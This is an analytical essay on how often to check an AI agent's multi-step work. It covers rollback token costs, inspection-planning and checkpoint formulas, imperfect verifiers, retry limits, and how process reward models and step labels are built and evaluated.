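Suppose each step of the sales report adds 1,000 tokens to the history, and the model reads the whole history, including the latest addition, at every step. It reads 1,000 tokens at step 1, 2,000 at step 2, and 16,000 at step 16, for a total of 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 16) = 136,000 tokens. Over n steps, the total is 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens read. In a run of 100 steps, the model would read about 5 million tokens.

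The further the agent has gone since its mistake at step 5, the more work it must redo after a rollback to the state after step 4. If a check after step 8 finds the duplicates, the agent redoes steps 5 to 8 and reads 5,000 + 6,000 + 7,000 + 8,000 = 26,000 tokens. If nobody notices until the run is over, it redoes steps 5 to 16 and reads 126,000 tokens. The later rollback repeats three times as many steps but requires reading 4.8 times as many tokens, because the agent reads a longer history at each later step.

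Providers offer a discount that weakens this effect. When a model has recently processed the beginning of a conversation, the provider can cache that work and charge less for reading the same text again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the time of its experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens of new input, a tenth of that ($0.125) for cached input, and $10 for output.

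The last column of the table shows all input as its full-price equivalent, assuming each step reads 1,000 new tokens and gets everything else from the cache.

| Work redone | Steps | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 only | 1 | 5,000 | 1,400 |
| Steps 5 to 8 | 4 | 26,000 | 6,200 |
| Steps 5 to 16 | 12 | 126,000 | 23,400 |
| The whole run | 16 | 136,000 | 28,000 |

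With the discount, the input costs 3.8 times as much if the error is found at the end as it does if the error is found after step 8, compared with 4.8 times without the discount. A larger discount brings this ratio closer to 3, since 12 steps are redone instead of 4. Including output also brings it closer to 3, because the model writes about as much at a late step as at an early one. If the model writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens that each step adds, redoing steps 5 to 8 costs 1.6 cents at the GPT-5 prices and redoing steps 5 to 16 costs 5.3 cents.

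For a run this short, the difference in token cost is almost irrelevant compared with an hour spent writing to clients. It matters for agents that take hundreds of steps, read large files or run thousands of times a day.

The discount lasts only until the cache expires, sometimes after a few minutes. If a person finds the duplicates the next morning, the agent has to read the first 4,000 tokens at full price again, which raises the cost of redoing steps 5 to 16 from 23,400 to 27,000. *FlowPlan* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that caching reduces the price of the repeated text but not the number of tokens the model processes. Caching therefore doesn't reduce the errors that a long context may cause, which Anchan and Sen measured on their ledger.

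All these figures are for a harness that removes the failed attempt from the history. If the agent instead carries on in the same conversation, the history keeps growing during the repair. The agent then reads 42,000 tokens instead of 26,000 to redo four steps after step 8, and 270,000 instead of 126,000 to redo twelve steps after step 16. Delay increases the tokens read even for a one-step repair, from 6,000 straight after step 5 to 17,000 after step 16.

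### What agents spend in practice

Bai and colleagues measured token spending on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. They ran eight models four times on each problem, using a harness that carried the full history forward. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost. They also divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into five phases, from setup to final cleanup, and found that cached input was the largest expense in every phase, although it had the lowest price per token.

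That fits the arithmetic above, but the cost of a step did not simply rise as the run went on. In one run that Bai and colleagues traced call by call, the charge for re-reading grew gradually, while the expensive steps were those where the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote scripts. The cost of a rollback therefore depends on which steps it repeats, not only on how many. Repeating one step that reads a large file may cost more than repeating several short ones.

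A second attempt can also use a different number of tokens from the first. When one model attempted the same problem four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. In the runs with high token use, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, and the extra tokens did not bring higher accuracy.

Agents also used more tokens on the problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi K2, an open model. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognize when they should give up. If so, a check during the run could save money by stopping a hopeless attempt. That benefit is separate from catching an error before other steps depend on it. The unsolved problems were presumably also harder, so the difference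 doesn't measure how much such a check would save.

Reviewing and correcting work can also use far more tokens than producing it. Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026), in *Tokenomics*, recorded 30 small programming tasks run with GPT-5 in ChatDev, a system in which several agents play roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester. On average, code review used 59.4% of the tokens and the initial coding 8.6%. During review, the agents repeatedly passed the code back and forth to refine it.

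ChatDev's review phase includes both looking for faults and changing the code, and the study doesn't separate them, so the 59.4% doesn't measure how much finding errors late adds to token use. The study also covers only one system and one model, and it counts tokens without weighting them by price. It does show that a check followed by a long discussion can easily use more tokens than the work under review, so a developer can't assume that early checks use few tokens.

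Neither Bai and colleagues nor Salim and Khatoonabadi measured how the effort needed to repair an agent's error depends on when it is found. This would be much easier to test with agents than with software teams, because a harness can copy a run. A researcher could plant the duplicates at step 5, make several copies of the run, and let each continue to a different point before a verifier reports them. The researcher would then measure the tokens and time each copy used, and the further errors it made, before it produced a correct report. Every copy would contain the same error, so any difference in these measures would come from the delay.

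## Calculating how often to check

Developers can calculate how far apart checks should be if they know how often steps go wrong and what it costs to run a check and to redo work. Factory engineers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1960s. A product passes through several manufacturing stages, any of which can damage it, and the plant has to decide after which stages to inspect it.

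### Inspection on a production line

Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) considers a plant that can choose both where to inspect and what share of the items to inspect there. It shows that under the cheapest plan, the plant inspects either every item or none at each stage. White's *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) reaches the same result, under certain conditions, for batches in which inspectors replace every defective item they find.

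The result depends on costs that add up item by item. If inspecting one item costs $1 and saves $1.50 on average, then so does inspecting the next, and the plant should inspect them all. If it saves only 50 cents, the plant should inspect none. The same applies to a distributor that runs the sales report for 500 branches. If all the merged tables are equally likely to be wrong and every wrong report does the same harm, checking a random 30% of the tables is never the cheapest plan. Partial checking makes sense for other reasons, such as to estimate the error rate or because some runs seem riskier than others.

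The plant still has to choose the stages. A line of 16 stages with a compulsory final inspection allows 2^15, or 32,768, different plans. Dynamic programming, a method that builds the best plan for a long line out of the best plans for shorter ones, finds the cheapest without trying them all. It works because a perfect inspection makes the past irrelevant: once inspectors have dealt with every defect after stage 8, it no longer matters where they inspected before that. Let d(i, j) be the expected cost of running stages i + 1 to j and then inspecting for everything that could have gone wrong since stage i. The lowest cost of reaching a clean state after stage j is

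f(j) = the smallest value of f(i) + d(i, j) over all i < j, starting from f(0) = 0.

The planner calculates f(1) through f(16) in order, which requires only 136 values of d. White's *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (1969) treats this as finding the shortest route across a map, where each d(i, j) is the length of a road between two inspection points.

*A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (Trippi, 1968) applied a variant of White's model to an imaginary production line of 48 identical stages. Each stage ruined 2% of the units and gave another 5% a repairable defect, and every defective unit that left the plant cost $20. For a batch of 1,000 units, the total cost was $19,386 without inspection, $4,548 with one inspection at the end and $3,580 with four inspections, which was the best plan. Eight inspections cost only 2% more than four, and moving six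 inspection points while keeping them roughly evenly spaced changed the total by less than 0.1%.

When stages differ, it is worth inspecting before an expensive one, so that the plant doesn't spend money on units that are already worthless. Trippi let the processing cost rise along the line until the last stage cost over ten times as much as before. The best plan then had 18 inspection points instead of four, with one after every second stage near the end. It is also worth inspecting before a stage that hides defects. Trippi's example is an assembly that is easy to test until its outer casing goes on. Step 9 in the sales report similarly hides any repeated order by reducing thousands of orders to a few totals.

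Such rules of thumb for placing inspections are plausible, but Peters and Williams noted in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations* (1984) that no one had yet tested how well each one worked.

Trippi assumes that inspectors never miss a defect. Eppen and Hurst's *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974) drops this assumption, which makes planning harder because the planner has to keep track of the chance that an error remains after each inspection. For example, four agent steps, each with a 5% error rate, have a 19% chance of containing at least one error. If the work then passes a check that accepts 20% of wrong work and rejects 10% of correct work, a 5% chance of an error remains. Eppen and Hurst found that the best policy at each stage usually, but not always, has one range of conditions in which to inspect and another in which not to.

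Inspectors may also be inconsistent. Ballou and Pazer's *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (1982) distinguishes inspectors with known, constant error rates from erratic ones, whose error rates vary at random. A model judge is probably closer to the erratic type, since its error rate depends on what it is judging.

### How an agent run differs from a production line

White's 1969 model assumes that defects at each stage arise independently and at a known rate. A factory can estimate that rate because it performs the same operation thousands of times. But an agent's errors cluster in difficult runs and can become more frequent as the context grows. The agent may also divide the same task into 12 steps one day and 30 the next.

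An agent's mistakes also take more work to repair than a factory's defects. In Trippi's model, a worker fixes a repairable defect at the inspection point, and the unit continues down the line without repeating any earlier stages. When an agent misses the duplicates at step 5, every later figure depends on the wrong table, so the agent has to fix the table and then redo those figures. If a defect can't be repaired, the factory scraps one unit and ships the other 999. The agent has only one report to deliver, so it must do the work again.

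The recursion for f(j) still works for an agent if d(i, j) accounts for redoing work. Computer engineers have studied how much work has to be redone when machines crash during long calculations.

### The checkpoint law

A long calculation on a large cluster will probably be interrupted by a hardware failure before it finishes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster used to train a language model, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, about one every three hours. Operators therefore save the state of the calculation at intervals and restart from the last saved state. The best interval minimizes the total time lost to saving and to repeating work after failures. In 1974 J. W. Young published a formula for it, √(2 × time to save × average time between failures), which John Daly refined in 2006.

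Zhao and colleagues derive the corresponding result for an agent. Saving a table uses almost no resources, so the overhead comes from the check. Suppose a run has n steps, each going wrong independently with probability e, and the harness checks the work after every k steps. Each step uses one unit of resources, and each check uses c units. The verifier makes no mistakes, and if it finds an error, the harness rolls back to the last checkpoint and the agent repeats all k steps.

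One attempt at a segment of k steps costs k + c. It succeeds only if all k steps are right, which has probability (1 − e)^k, so a segment takes (1 − e)^(−k) attempts on average. With n/k segments, the expected cost of the run is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)^(−k).

The table gives this cost for an error rate of 5% and a check that costs as much as four steps.

| Check after every | Chance that a segment passes | Cost of a 16-step run | Cost of a 100-step run |
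|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 95% | 84 | 526 |
| 2 steps | 90% | 53 | 332 |
| 4 steps | 81% | 39 | 246 |
| 5 steps | 77% | | 233 |
| 8 steps | 66% | 36 | |
| 10 steps | 60% | | 234 |
| 16 steps | 44% | 45 | |
| 20 steps | 36% | | 335 |
| 50 steps | 8% | | 1,404 |
| 100 steps | 0.6% | | 17,566 |

For the 16-step sales report, two checks are slightly cheaper than four, and a single check at the end costs only a quarter more than the best plan. For a 100-step run, checking only at the end costs about 75 times as much as checking every five or ten steps, because the agent would need 169 attempts on average to complete a run without an error.

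To find the best interval, Zhao and colleagues take the logarithm of T(k) and set its derivative to zero. Writing β for −ln(1 − e), which is close to e when e is small, they get k² + ck = c/β, and therefore

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c).

With e = 5% and c = 4, this gives an interval of 7.05 steps. When c × e is small, the formula simplifies to k ≈ √(c/e). Here c × e is 0.2, so the approximation gives 8.9 steps, which is noticeably too long, and the exact formula is safer. With the approximation, though, it is easier to see that checks should come half as often if c quadruples or e falls to a quarter of its value.

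Young's formula would give a longer interval of 12.6 steps because it is designed for crashes, which are noticed immediately and waste half a segment on average. An agent's error usually stays hidden until the next check, so it wastes the whole segment. Clusters have some hidden faults too. Lablup's operators kept excluding certain machines that had become slow without failing. The slowdown produced no error code and showed up only when the operators compared speeds across training sessions.

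A rough estimate of the error rate is enough to use the formula. Suppose the true rate is 5% and c is 4. A developer who believes the rate is 1.25% would check every 16 steps, and a long run would cost 26% more than the minimum. One who believes it is 20% would check every 3 steps, and the run would cost 21% more. If the estimate is off by a factor of two instead of four, the extra cost is less than 10%.

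### What happens without a full restart

Checking a 100-step run only at the end takes an enormous amount of computation only if every error is absorbing and the harness discards the whole segment after a rejection. In practice, nobody would let an agent start over 169 times.

If the harness saves the state after every step, the verifier could use binary search to find the first faulty state after the final check fails, and the agent could redo the work from that step on. The search takes at most seven more checks in a 100-step run. With the same error rate and the same number of units per check, the run would use less than 540 units on average instead of 17,566. That is still more than twice as many as checking every five or ten steps would use, but other considerations could outweigh the difference. The calculation again assumes a perfect verifier.

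Errors that the agent repairs before the check also don't belong in the formula, since they don't cause a rollback. In the earlier sample of sales reports, leaving out repaired and harmless errors lowered the error rate from 5% to 1.5%. At that rate, a single check before the email goes out becomes the better choice, because it takes 25 units per report, compared with 27 for checking every eight steps. How a developer counts errors can therefore determine whether a short run needs any check before the end.

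### Why the price of a check needs a fixed part

The calculation so far assumes that a check takes the same effort however many steps it covers. If the effort grows in proportion to the number of steps, spacing out the checks saves nothing. Eight checks of one step each take as much effort as one check of eight steps, and they catch errors earlier. Zhao and colleagues show that the total effort per step is then (1 + v)(1 − e)^(−k), where v is the effort of checking one step. This rises as k increases, so checking every step is always best.

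Most real checks have both a fixed cost and a cost per step. A model judge, for example, has to read the instructions and the task each time, plus the steps it is checking. If checking k steps costs v + ηk, the best interval follows from the same formula as before, with c replaced by v/(1 + η). The next table compares three checks that all cost 4 units when they cover eight steps, with a 5% error rate.

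| Price of a check | Price when it covers 8 steps | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 4 | 7.1 steps |
| 2 units plus 0.25 per step | 4 | 4.8 steps |
| 0.5 per step | 4 | 1 step |

A developer has to measure the price of a check at two or more intervals to tell these cases apart.

The fixed part has the same effect in a factory. Trippi varied the fixed cost of an inspection station on a line of ten stages. At $15 or less per station for each batch, the best plan was to inspect after every stage. At about $17, the best plan changed to five stations, and it stayed at five until the cost passed $50.

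How much of the work in a check is fixed depends on what the verifier looks at. A program that counts repeated order numbers examines only the current table, so it does the same work whether the agent took two steps or ten to produce it. Zhao and colleagues assume a verifier of this kind, which compares only the states before and after a segment. A judge that has to read every step does more work on a longer segment. A person may need several minutes to remember the task, however long the segment is, which is a strong reason not to interrupt people after every step.

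### When steps have different costs or error rates

A fixed interval is best only if all the steps are alike. Otherwise, the developer can use the earlier recursion for f(j), where d(i, j) is the total cost of steps i + 1 to j and the check, divided by the probability that all those steps are right.

Suppose step 9 of the sales report takes 20 units because the agent has to read a very large file, and nothing else changes. The run now takes 65 units with a check every eight steps and 63 with a check every four. The recursion gives a better plan, with checks after steps 8, 9 and 16, for a total of 59 units. The check after step 8 follows the factory rule of inspecting before an expensive stage. That rule doesn't cover the check after step 9, which is worthwhile because without it an error in any later step of the same segment, however short that step is, would force the agent to repeat step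 9.

Error rates are harder to know than costs. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of their law that doesn't require errors to be independent. It needs only a lower and an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step, given everything that has happened so far in the run. The expected cost then lies between the values of T(k) at those two limits. If the chance of an error at each step of the sales report is somewhere between 2% and 10%, and a check costs 4 units, the limits are:

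| Check after every | Lowest expected cost | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 35 | 49 |
| 8 steps | 28 | 56 |
| 16 steps | 28 | 108 |

A developer who is unsure of the error rate has a reason to check more often than the best single estimate suggests. Checking every four steps takes a little more work in total than a single final check if the agent turns out to be reliable, but much less if it doesn't.

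### When the verifier makes mistakes

Zhao and colleagues also calculate the effect of false accepts and false rejects when a verifier checks every step. Let p_a be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong step and p_r the chance that it rejects a correct one. If it rejects a step, the agent tries again, with a fresh and independent chance of success. An attempt can end in three ways:

- The step is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability a = (1 − e)(1 − p_r).
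- The step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability b = e × p_a.
- The verifier rejects the step, and the agent tries again.

The agent needs 1/(a + b) attempts per step on average. A fraction q = b/(a + b) of the steps the verifier accepts are wrong, so the whole run succeeds with probability (1 − q)^n. The figures below are for 16 steps with a 5% error rate.

| Verifier | False accepts | False rejects | Runs that succeed | Attempts per step |
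|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 44% | 1 |
| Fairly good | 20% | 10% | 83% | 1.16 |
| Poor | 60% | 30% | 49% | 1.44 |

The fairly good verifier nearly doubles the success rate. The poor one raises it by five percentage points, but the agent does 44% more work and the developer pays for 23 checks per run.

Passing a check multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by p_a/(1 − p_r), the rate at which wrong work passes divided by the rate at which correct work passes. This ratio is 0.22 for the fairly good verifier and 0.86 for the poor one. If both kinds of work pass equally often, the check has no effect on accuracy. The smaller model in Mohammadi's test rejected every correct run and accepted 1% of the faulty ones, so if a harness kept retrying until such a verifier accepted something, everything it accepted would be wrong.

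Longer runs need stricter verifiers. If a verifier rejects 10% of correct steps, keeping the risk of failure below 10% means it can accept at most 11% of wrong steps in a 16-step run and at most 1.7% in a 100-step run.

Running a verifier twice and accepting a step only if both verdicts are positive makes the check stricter. If the two verdicts are independent, 96% of runs succeed with the fairly good verifier, at 1.30 attempts per step. But a model that checks the same work twice will often make the same mistake both times. If it accepts the same 20% of wrong steps every time, the second verdict catches no additional errors. Its false rejects still cause more retries, and each retry is another chance to produce an error that the verifier accepts. The success rate then falls slightly, to 81%. Repeated checks are therefore worth running only if they fail in different ways, for instance because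 one is a program and the other a model.

The same formulas can be applied to longer segments by treating each segment as one large step. With the fairly good verifier, and a price of 4 units per check, the results for the sales report are:

| Check after every | Runs that succeed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 83% | 92 |
| 4 steps | 82% | 42 |
| 8 steps | 81% | 36 |
| 16 steps | 78% | 39 |

If the verifier is equally accurate however much work it checks at once, checking more often hardly improves the result, because frequent checks give it more chances to catch errors but also more chances to accept them. Checking every step costs more than twice as much as checking every four steps and improves the result by only one percentage point. The case for checking every step therefore depends on whether a verifier judges short pieces of work more accurately than long ones, which can't be determined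 from this calculation.

An imperfect check that uses few resources can run at every step, combined with a perfect check that uses more and runs less often. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a run has 1,020 steps and an error rate of 5%. The imperfect check uses 0.2 units of resources, with 1% false accepts and 5% false rejects, and the perfect check uses 2. With only the perfect check, the best interval is about five steps, and the run uses 1.81 units per step. With two imperfect checks at every step and no perfect check, the run uses 1.63 units per step but has a risk of failure of up to 5%. With one imperfect check at every step and a perfect check every 51 steps, the run uses 1.41 units per step and no errors remain. The imperfect check removes so many errors that the perfect check rarely finds one, so the harness rarely has to discard 51 steps.

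### When retries repeat the same mistake

All of these results hold only if each retry gives the agent a fresh chance of getting the step right, which it doesn't if the agent has misunderstood the task.

In the extreme case, a step that goes wrong once goes wrong on every attempt. A perfect verifier then rejects it forever, and the run never ends. An imperfect verifier is more dangerous because it eventually accepts the mistake if retries are unlimited. If it accepts 20% of wrong work and each verdict is independent, the same mistake has a 49% chance of passing within three attempts and an 89% chance within ten. With unlimited retries, the success rate of the 16-step run falls from 83% to 44%, the same as without checks, but the agent makes 1.31 attempts per step and the developer pays for a check on each one.

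A limit on retries, which Afoud and Wu require, prevents this. If the harness stops the run and asks a person after three rejections in a row, 43% of runs produce a correct sales report, 22% send out a wrong one and 35% stop for help. The limit reduces the share of wrong reports from 56% to 22% by turning many of them into requests for help, not by making the agent better at the task.

Besides asking for another attempt, the harness can send back the verifier's comments, switch to a different model, or return to an earlier checkpoint in case the misunderstanding began there. A developer can test whether plain retries work by rerunning rejected steps several times from the same saved state. If 5% of first attempts are wrong but half of the second attempts after a rejection are too, the formulas will badly underestimate how many retries are needed.

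Restarts have the same limit on computer clusters. Lablup recorded 12 series of automatic restarts after training jobs failed, with 73 attempts in all, and only four series ended with the job running again. That was still a better rate than operators achieved by hand. Restarting can't fix a fault that is still there when the job resumes, and the study discusses such structural failures as a limit of the method.

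### Testing the law on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions on the chain of 16 arithmetic steps mentioned earlier. At each step, GPT-6 Astra multiplied a number of up to 16 digits by a given constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits of the result. An error in one step makes the next starting number wrong, so errors are absorbing, a condition for the law to apply. They estimated the error rate on one set of chains and fixed their predictions before comparing them with results on other chains.

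In one experiment, a program that had the right answers checked the work. The program used negligible compute, so Zhao and colleagues counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls and calculated how much compute each interval between checks would have used.

| Check after every | Attempts per segment, forecast | Attempts per segment, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 steps | 1.222 | 1.208 |
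| 16 steps | 2.230 | 2.083 |

The formula's forecast of the best interval matched the measured one at every price: 4 steps at a price of 1, 8 steps at a price of 4 and 16 steps at a price of 16. The match at the highest price is weaker evidence, because the formula's costs for checking every 8 and every 16 steps are within 1% of each other. Since the prices were assigned, the experiment tests whether the model's errors are random enough for the formula to predict the number of retries, not how much a real check costs.

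In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra itself as the verifier, and each check took a measured 0.874 model calls. They compared several policies on 100 new chains each, including no checks, voting among repeated answers, checking every step, rolling back segments, and combining step checks with rollback. They were looking for the policy that used the least compute while failing on no more than 10% of chains. A rule fixed in advance gave an interval of four steps between checks, and this policy used the least compute of those that met the target. It failed on one of its 100 chains and used 25.2 units of compute, as forecast, with a 95% interval from 24.1 to 26.4. On a separate set of 100 chains without any checks, the model got 51 right.

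The forecasts were accurate even though the error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, which is encouraging for developers who know only the average rate. But unlike most work, this task allows four steps to be combined into one, because four multiplications and additions in a row are equivalent to a single multiplication and addition with different constants. A program worked out those constants before each check, so the model could verify four steps with no more effort than one. Zhao and colleagues didn't count the program's work in their totals. If the model had needed to repeat all four steps, the work per check would have grown with the interval, and checking every step would have taken the least work overall.

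For the sales report, no single operation is equivalent to removing duplicates, converting currencies, matching orders to clients and joining the tables. A verifier therefore has to either test properties of the result, such as whether any order appears twice, or go through the steps.

As a verifier, GPT-6 Astra accepted its own natural mistakes at a different rate from mistakes that Zhao and colleagues had planted. A developer who estimates p_a by planting faults may therefore use the wrong value in the formula.

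## Judging a step before its result is known

Checking every step is worthwhile only if a verifier judges short pieces of work more accurately than long ones. The verifier has less to read when it checks a single step, but the evidence needed to tell whether the step was right may not exist yet.

Suppose the three regional databases in the sales report use different product codes. At step 6, while converting currencies, the agent also combines order lines for the same product, matching them by product name. But the distributor sells a "standard filter" in two sizes under one name, so the agent treats them as a single product. This doesn't affect total sales at step 9 or growth at step 10. At step 11, when the agent ranks the products, the combined filter wrongly comes out on top.

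A verifier that checks step 6 as soon as it ends can easily misjudge it. Merging products by name would do no harm if every name were unique, and the agent might still repair the damage at step 11 if it noticed that one filter had two prices. A more careful rule, such as matching products by the company's official codes, could also fail if one region had reused an old code for a new product that quarter, and nothing at step 6 would reveal the problem. Merging by name may even be right if the client asked the distributor to list all sizes together, but a verifier given only step 6 has no access to that request.

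Exploration is hard to judge for a different reason. A step can be reasonable to try even if nothing from it goes into the report. Before choosing a rule, for example, the agent might open the product catalogue and find that it doesn't list sizes. A strict verifier might reject that step as waste.

### Validity, progress and prospects

Judging a step is difficult partly because people mean different things by a good step. *Validity* is whether the step was right, given the instructions and the information the agent had. *Progress* is whether the step moved the agent closer to the goal. *Prospects* are the chance that the run will succeed from that point.

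| Step in the sales report | Valid? | Progress? | Prospects afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a catalogue that turns out not to list sizes | Yes | Hardly any | Unchanged |
| Merging by name when two products share a name | No | Less than it seems | Poor, unless the agent notices at step 11 |
| Matching by official codes when one region has reused a code | Yes | Less than it seems | Poor |
| Converting currencies correctly in a table that still contains duplicates | Yes, given its input | Some | Poor |

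Researchers disagree about steps like the one in the last row. Anchan and Sen would have counted it as correct, because they judged each step of their ledger on the input it received. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent runs with human labels, counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier error that the agent hasn't corrected. A developer who compares error rates from two studies needs to know which rule each one used.

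A run can also fail even when most of its steps are valid. In Fan and colleagues' data, the smallest model completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it stopped early on difficult tasks, before making more mistakes.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish *process reward models*, which judge whether the current step is correct, from *value models*, which predict whether the work will reach the right answer. Many developers blur this distinction by training process reward models on data about the work's prospects.

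Ideally, a harness would base a rollback decision on the run's prospects. If the run has a 60% chance of success from its current state and would have a 70% chance after redoing step 6, rolling back gains ten percentage points, which the developer can weigh against the extra work. Nobody can observe prospects directly, but a program can sometimes confirm at once that a step is valid. A live check therefore usually has to test validity and treat it as a sign of prospects.

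### How researchers label steps

To train or test a verifier, researchers need steps labeled right or wrong. They get the labels from people, from repeated attempts to finish the task, or from the final result. A model judge can replace the people, but the labels then contain its mistakes.

Fan and colleagues had two annotators independently label every step in 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The runs contained 8,509 steps and came from five models working on 200 tasks, which included web research, long series of tool calls and customer service. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration and failures outside the agent's control, such as a dead link. The annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. They could consult official solutions and labels suggested by three models, which may have influenced them. When a separate group labelled 100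 of the runs without the models' suggestions, its labels matched the original ones on 84% of steps.

Agreement between annotators doesn't rule out hindsight bias. Both read the finished run, so they may mark the merge at step 6 as wrong because they have seen what it did to the ranking at step 11. A verifier working during the run doesn't have that information.

To label step 6 of a run, a researcher can have a model finish the task several times from the state after that step and count how often the final answer is right. This method, called Monte Carlo estimation, requires tasks with known answers, but nobody has to judge the steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used eight completions and, in one version, labelled a step as correct if at least one of them reached the right answer.

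The labels are meant to show whether a step is correct, but the completions measure how likely the model is to finish the task from that step. Suppose step 6 is wrong, and the model repairs the damage in 20% of its completions. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%, so the wrong step will usually be labeled "correct". Now suppose step 6 is right, but the rest of the task is so hard that only 5% of completions succeed. All eight fail 66% of the time, and the correct step is then labeled "wrong". A stronger model makes the first kind of labeling error more likely and the second less likely.

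Besides this noise, *SCAN* (2025) names the amount of computation as the method's other main problem. Labeling a single run of the sales report with eight completions after each of the first 15 steps would take 960 steps, as many as 60 full runs. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), OmegaPRM reduces the work by using binary search to find the first wrong step, which is all that training requires. With an agent, each completion also needs its own copy of the databases and the mailbox so that the experiment doesn't send clients dozens of reports.

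The easiest way to label steps is to give each one the label of the final result, so that every step in a successful run counts as correct and every step in a failed run counts as wrong. This would mislabel many steps in Fan and colleagues' data, where annotators marked between 26% and 64% of the steps in failed runs as correct, and between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful runs as wrong, depending on the type of task. The share of correct steps in failed runs would probably have been higher if annotators had judged each step based on the input it received.

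A more careful method fits a score for each step so that the scores in a run add up to its result. Across many runs, a choice that occurs mainly in failures will get a low score. But if the agent always merges by name and always ranks products afterwards, the results can't show which of the two steps causes the failures.

### From mathematics to agents

Researchers first compared these labels on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that training on final answers and training on steps led to similar rates of wrong answers on school word problems. To get the reasoning right as well, they needed step labels or a model that imitated those labels.

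*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, reported a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. Using step labels from a larger model instead of people, it found that verifiers trained on steps were better at picking the best of 500 solutions than verifiers trained on outcomes, at every amount of training data. Checking only final answers rewards solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and such solutions may be unusually common in the test set. But step labels also did better than outcome labels from the larger model, which are less prone to that mistake. The experiment only tested how well verifiers choose among finished solutions, so it doesn't show whether they can reject a wrong step while the work is still going on.

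Because human labels are expensive, many later projects used repeated completion instead. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who develop Alibaba's Qwen models, tried this on a large scale and were disappointed with the results. They trained verifiers on labels from three sources and tested how well each could find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognize that there was none. The scores combine accuracy on faulty and correct solutions.

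| Source of labels | Training samples | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Repeated completion | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |

The verifier trained using repeated completion was the best on easy problems and the worst on hard ones. On the hardest set, it flagged errors in 46% of fully correct solutions, versus 14% for the verifier trained on human labels. This is to be expected if completions from correct steps often fail on hard problems.

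The ranking changed when the same verifiers had to choose the best of eight solutions. The verifier trained on labels from repeated completion scored highest, at 65.9%, and the one trained on human labels scored lowest, at 64.9%. A simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%. The differences are small, but they show that success at choosing solutions is poor evidence that a verifier can find errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions reach the right answer through faulty steps, so accepting such steps doesn't lower a verifier's score when only the answer counts. They improved their training data by keeping only the solutions where repeated completion and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. Training on the remaining data, about 40% of the original set, worked about as well as training on the full set with the judge's labels.

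Researchers have also adapted process reward models to agents. Xi and colleagues (2025) observe that an agent's action often isn't clearly correct or incorrect, so their *AgentPRM* scores each action by how promising the resulting state is and how much progress the action makes.

### How well models judge agents' steps

Fan and colleagues asked 20 models to label steps that people had already labelled. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. Roughly 63% of the steps were labelled correct, so a judge that called every step correct would have outscored several of the smaller models. Finding the first wrong step was harder. The best model did this, or correctly found no error, in 65.8% of runs.

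Fan and colleagues examined two models' mistakes in detail. Both models called too many steps correct and had the most trouble with neutral ones. Fan and colleagues explain that the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses what it found.

Every model was given the complete run, including what happened after the step it was judging. A verifier working during the run wouldn't have those later steps, so it would probably do worse on steps like the merge. The models date from late 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may judge steps better.

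Finding the step that caused a failure is even harder. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs in which several agents worked together. Its labels mark the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or almost half an hour per log, and each was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

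The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The table shows how often it identified the step with the mistake without being given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Logs of up to 10 steps | Logs of 5 to 130 steps |
|---|---|---|
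| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 16.6% | 6.9% |

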